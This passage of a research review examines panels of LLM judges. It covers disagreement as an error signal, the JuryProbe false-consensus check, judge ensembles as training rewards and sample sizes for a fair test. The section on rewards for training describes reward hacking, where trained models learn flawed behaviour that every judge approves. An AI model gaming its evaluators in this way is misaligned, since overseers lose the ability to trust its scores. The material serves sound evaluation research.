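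Disagreement between different models can also warn of a wrong answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on a broad knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family was as good at exposing wrong answers as a much stronger model. On open-ended trivia questions, using a stronger model helped.

No rule based on disagreement can catch a unanimous error. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, address this by estimating in advance whether a panel's agreement is safe to trust. Their three small judges label claims as true or false without seeing any evidence. The method works in four steps:

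1. The judges label a set of claims that the operator knows to be false.
2. The operator measures the correlation between the judges' mistaken acceptances, and divides the share of claims that all three accept by the share expected if they erred independently. This ratio is the *false-consensus lift*.
3. The panel counts as high-risk if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the lift exceeds 1.5, and a statistical test finds that chance is an unlikely explanation.
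4. The judges of a high-risk panel then recheck, with trusted evidence, every new claim that their majority accepts. Rejected claims stay rejected.

The table shows results for claims in which Zhou and Lin had altered a number. Each trial used 150 true and 150 false claims.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims checked against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without evidence | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
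| Check split votes | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| *JuryProbe*: check accepted claims | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Checking split votes left 20.1% of the false claims accepted, the same share that all three judges had accepted. *JuryProbe*'s rule removed those claims too, with about the same number of checks. But the rule doesn't recheck rejected claims, so it lost 42% of the true claims. Checking split votes recovered some of them. An operator who cares about both kinds of error would also want to check split rejections.

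When a panel counts as high-risk, the operator checks everything it accepts, so the measurement is useful only for showing when those checks can be skipped. In one set of items, the false claims contradicted themselves and the judges spotted nearly all of them. The panel never counted as high-risk there, so the operator could skip looking up evidence for 28% of claims, which raised the share of false claims let through from 0.9% to 1.3%. When Zhou and Lin later replaced those false claims with ones made by altering numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the new ones. The operator therefore has to repeat the measurement whenever the items change. Zhou and Lin also could not show that any panel was safe on naturally occurring claims.

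The perfect scores depend on having evidence that directly contradicts the false claim. When the evidence came from a basic keyword search over scientific abstracts, false acceptances still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to about 30%.

The lift can also mislead when read alone. It was 18 for claims with altered names and 3 for claims with altered numbers, yet the share that all three judges accepted was 3% for names and 16% for numbers. Each judge rarely accepted an altered name, so independent errors would almost never have coincided, and even a few shared errors produced a large ratio.

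If there is no trusted evidence, an operator can at least have a person check a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as on Kohli's panel, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one error.

### Rewards for training

In the first two uses, the items don't depend on the judges. In training, the model produces more of whatever the judges reward, so rare errors that the judges share can become common.

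Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse a simple form of this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, where a system writes $K$ replies and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. As with the share of wrong votes, adding judges reduces the variance $v$ of the average score's error only down to the part that comes from errors the judges share. If the judges have no constant bias on that prompt and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the score overstates the chosen reply's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average.

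Suppose 100 replies are equally good, each judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mark, and any two judges' errors correlate at 0.5. On average, one judge will overrate the winning reply by 2.5 marks, a panel of four by 2.0 and an unlimited panel by 1.8. If the system writes 10,000 replies instead, the unlimited panel will overrate the winner by 2.7 marks, more than the single judge did with 100. Four independent judges would overrate the winner of 100 replies by about 1.3 marks, and an unlimited panel of independent judges wouldn't overrate it at all.

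Close agreement can hide a large shared error, as the earlier example of averaged scores showed. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can identify such an error without outside evidence or further assumptions. The Ising model can identify one only by assuming a particular form of dependence.

Researchers found the same limit earlier in reward models, which learn to score replies from human preferences. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not end it. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, systems trained against the ensembles learned flawed behavior that every member rewarded. This is a bad sign for varying budgets within one model, since the judges would share both their pretraining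 and their fine-tuning.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble approaches the best possible result if the members' errors average out. If the members share a bias, training converges on a model that fits that bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school mathematics from its own verdicts averaged with those of three models from other companies. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but after long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

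Averaging the judges' scores could be refined by rewarding only what every judge approves, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab tested both refinements with five judges, which chose among a small model's 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 37% of the problems. Plain averaging chose a correct attempt on 10.0% of the problems and each refinement did so on 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best single judge chose correctly on 7.5%, which was also not clearly different.

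Requiring every judge's approval may or may not help a varied panel, depending on how the judges' errors overlap. If a quick judge wrongly approves everything that a slow one wrongly approves, adding the quick judge blocks no more bad outputs. If each judge catches some bad outputs that the other approves, the model has to find outputs that deceive both. These may be rare among ordinary outputs, but training will favor them, so an operator should measure the overlap again on outputs from late in training.

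Disagreement might instead help identify which outputs people should label. Choosing examples this way worked for Krogh and Vedelsby's small networks, but Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models in which it was no better than choosing at random.

### The nearest studies to a direct test

No published study appears to have built a panel by varying a single model's reasoning budget or context and then scored the panel's combined verdict, though two come fairly close.

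*SLMJury* tested 13 small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens, asking them to decide whether a solution was correct given a reference answer. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the shorter limit on mathematics, while eight were more accurate with the longer limit on general reasoning. On a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B scored 71% with 10 tokens and 95% with 8,192. The best budget therefore depends on the subject, which an operator can usually identify without a panel.

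The study also formed every possible three-judge jury from its five best judges, each at its own best token limit. The most accurate jury combined Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B at 10 tokens with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus at 8,192. It was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, a difference smaller than the sampling error. But this jury mixed models as well as budgets, and its members were all close to the same maximum accuracy.

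The closest study of varying a judge's context is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text, which contained 150 planted errors, and then reviewed them. It did about equally well in the original conversation and in a new one without the original request (F1 scores of 27.1% and 28.6%). Two reviews in new conversations together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between models. Song warns that the records of the same-model reviews are unverified.

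*VeriHarness* (2026) gives reasons why a model might still catch its own errors when its context changes. A checker can see several conflicting attempts, focus on one claim and look up evidence that the original attempts missed. These reasons support giving judges new evidence more than they support hiding what judges already have.

### A test at equal cost

A fair test has to spend the same amount on every approach. A convenient unit is about 14 cents, which at Grayzel's prices paid for either one grading of a proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort or four at the default effort.

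| Approach | Judges for each item |
|---|---|
| Best judge at full budget | One high-effort run with the whole file |
| Resampled judge | Four default runs with the whole file |
| Varied panel | One default run with the whole file, two with different parts of it, and as many runs without reasoning as the remaining money buys |
| Different models | One default run of the best judge and runs of models from other companies |

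The researcher should choose the best judge on separate labelled items. The compute total should also include any runs needed to measure the judges' correlations, as it does in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), which studies how to divide a token budget among several models.

Resampling can be a strong competitor to a varied panel, so it needs a serious attempt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had a judge score four replies without reasoning. The judge had to give the best reply the highest mark, and ties counted as errors. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, but ties also fell from 20.4% of items to 4.5%, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. A test should therefore include a rule for ties that doesn't favour panels with more votes. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, matched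 the worst-case precision of equal resampling with about half as many runs by running the judge more often on items where the scores vary most.

More runs can't remove a consistent error, though. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from the same model, so even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only 1.0 to 1.9 independent runs.

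Next, the researcher has to check that each variation took effect. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), switching on "thinking" produced an average of 33 reasoning tokens in one model and 2,639 in another, so the researcher should count each judge's reasoning tokens. The researcher should also reverse a decisive clause in each judge's extract to see whether the verdict changes.

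The test also needs items that target known blind spots, such as rules with a buried exception, or a long wrong reply beside a short right one. The researcher should write these items so that the right verdict is certain, rather than collect them from the best judge's past failures. Some of those failures were bad luck, so any second run would appear to correct them.

The same problem affects claims that more effort turns right answers into wrong ones. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), one model failed all four attempts at medium effort on each of five tasks it had solved at low effort. If the model has a 25% chance of solving a task on each attempt at either setting, it will fail four times in a row 32% of the time.

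The main result should be the share of the best judge's errors that disagreement reveals. The three panels share one default run of the best judge, so the researcher can count how many of that run's errors each panel reveals. Each panel should refer the same number of items, say the 10% with the most disagreement, because otherwise a panel could reveal every error by disagreeing about every item.

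Raw overlap between judges' errors isn't enough to tell whether the judges are unusually diverse, because it also depends on their error rates. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the percentage of errors made by either judge that both made, two independent judges would overlap by about 16% if each had an error rate of 28%, and by about 21% if each had an error rate of 34%.

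### How many items

Suppose that one approach succeeds alone on a share $b$ of the cases and the other succeeds alone on a share $c$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases should be about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

The number of items needed to show that turning reasoning on improves a judge's accuracy can vary widely by task. It would take about 65 items at the rates for reasoning problems and about 5,000 at the rates for chat.

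The test of the main result uses only the items the best judge gets wrong. If the varied panel reveals 25% of these errors that resampling misses, and resampling reveals 10% that the varied panel misses, the test needs about 120 errors. Finding that many takes 1,200 items if the judge is wrong on 10% of them, or about 3,100 if it is wrong on 3.9%, as on chat. Comparing the varied panel with all three alternatives requires a stricter significance level and about a third more items, or 1,600 at the 10% error rate. If the combined verdicts of the two approaches differ on 8% of items, detecting a two-point difference in their accuracy would also take about 1,600 items, and a one-point difference would take about 6,300.

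The blind-spot items need a separate count. If a panel fails to expose any of 150 unanimous errors, it probably exposes fewer than 2% of errors of that kind. This holds only if the items are really different, and fifty versions of the kettle case may all depend on the same misreading. For the same reason, Song based the significance tests on the experiment's 30 documents rather than its 900 reviews.

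At Grayzel's prices, running all four approaches on 1,600 items would cost less than $1,000. Reliable gold labels would probably cost more than that.
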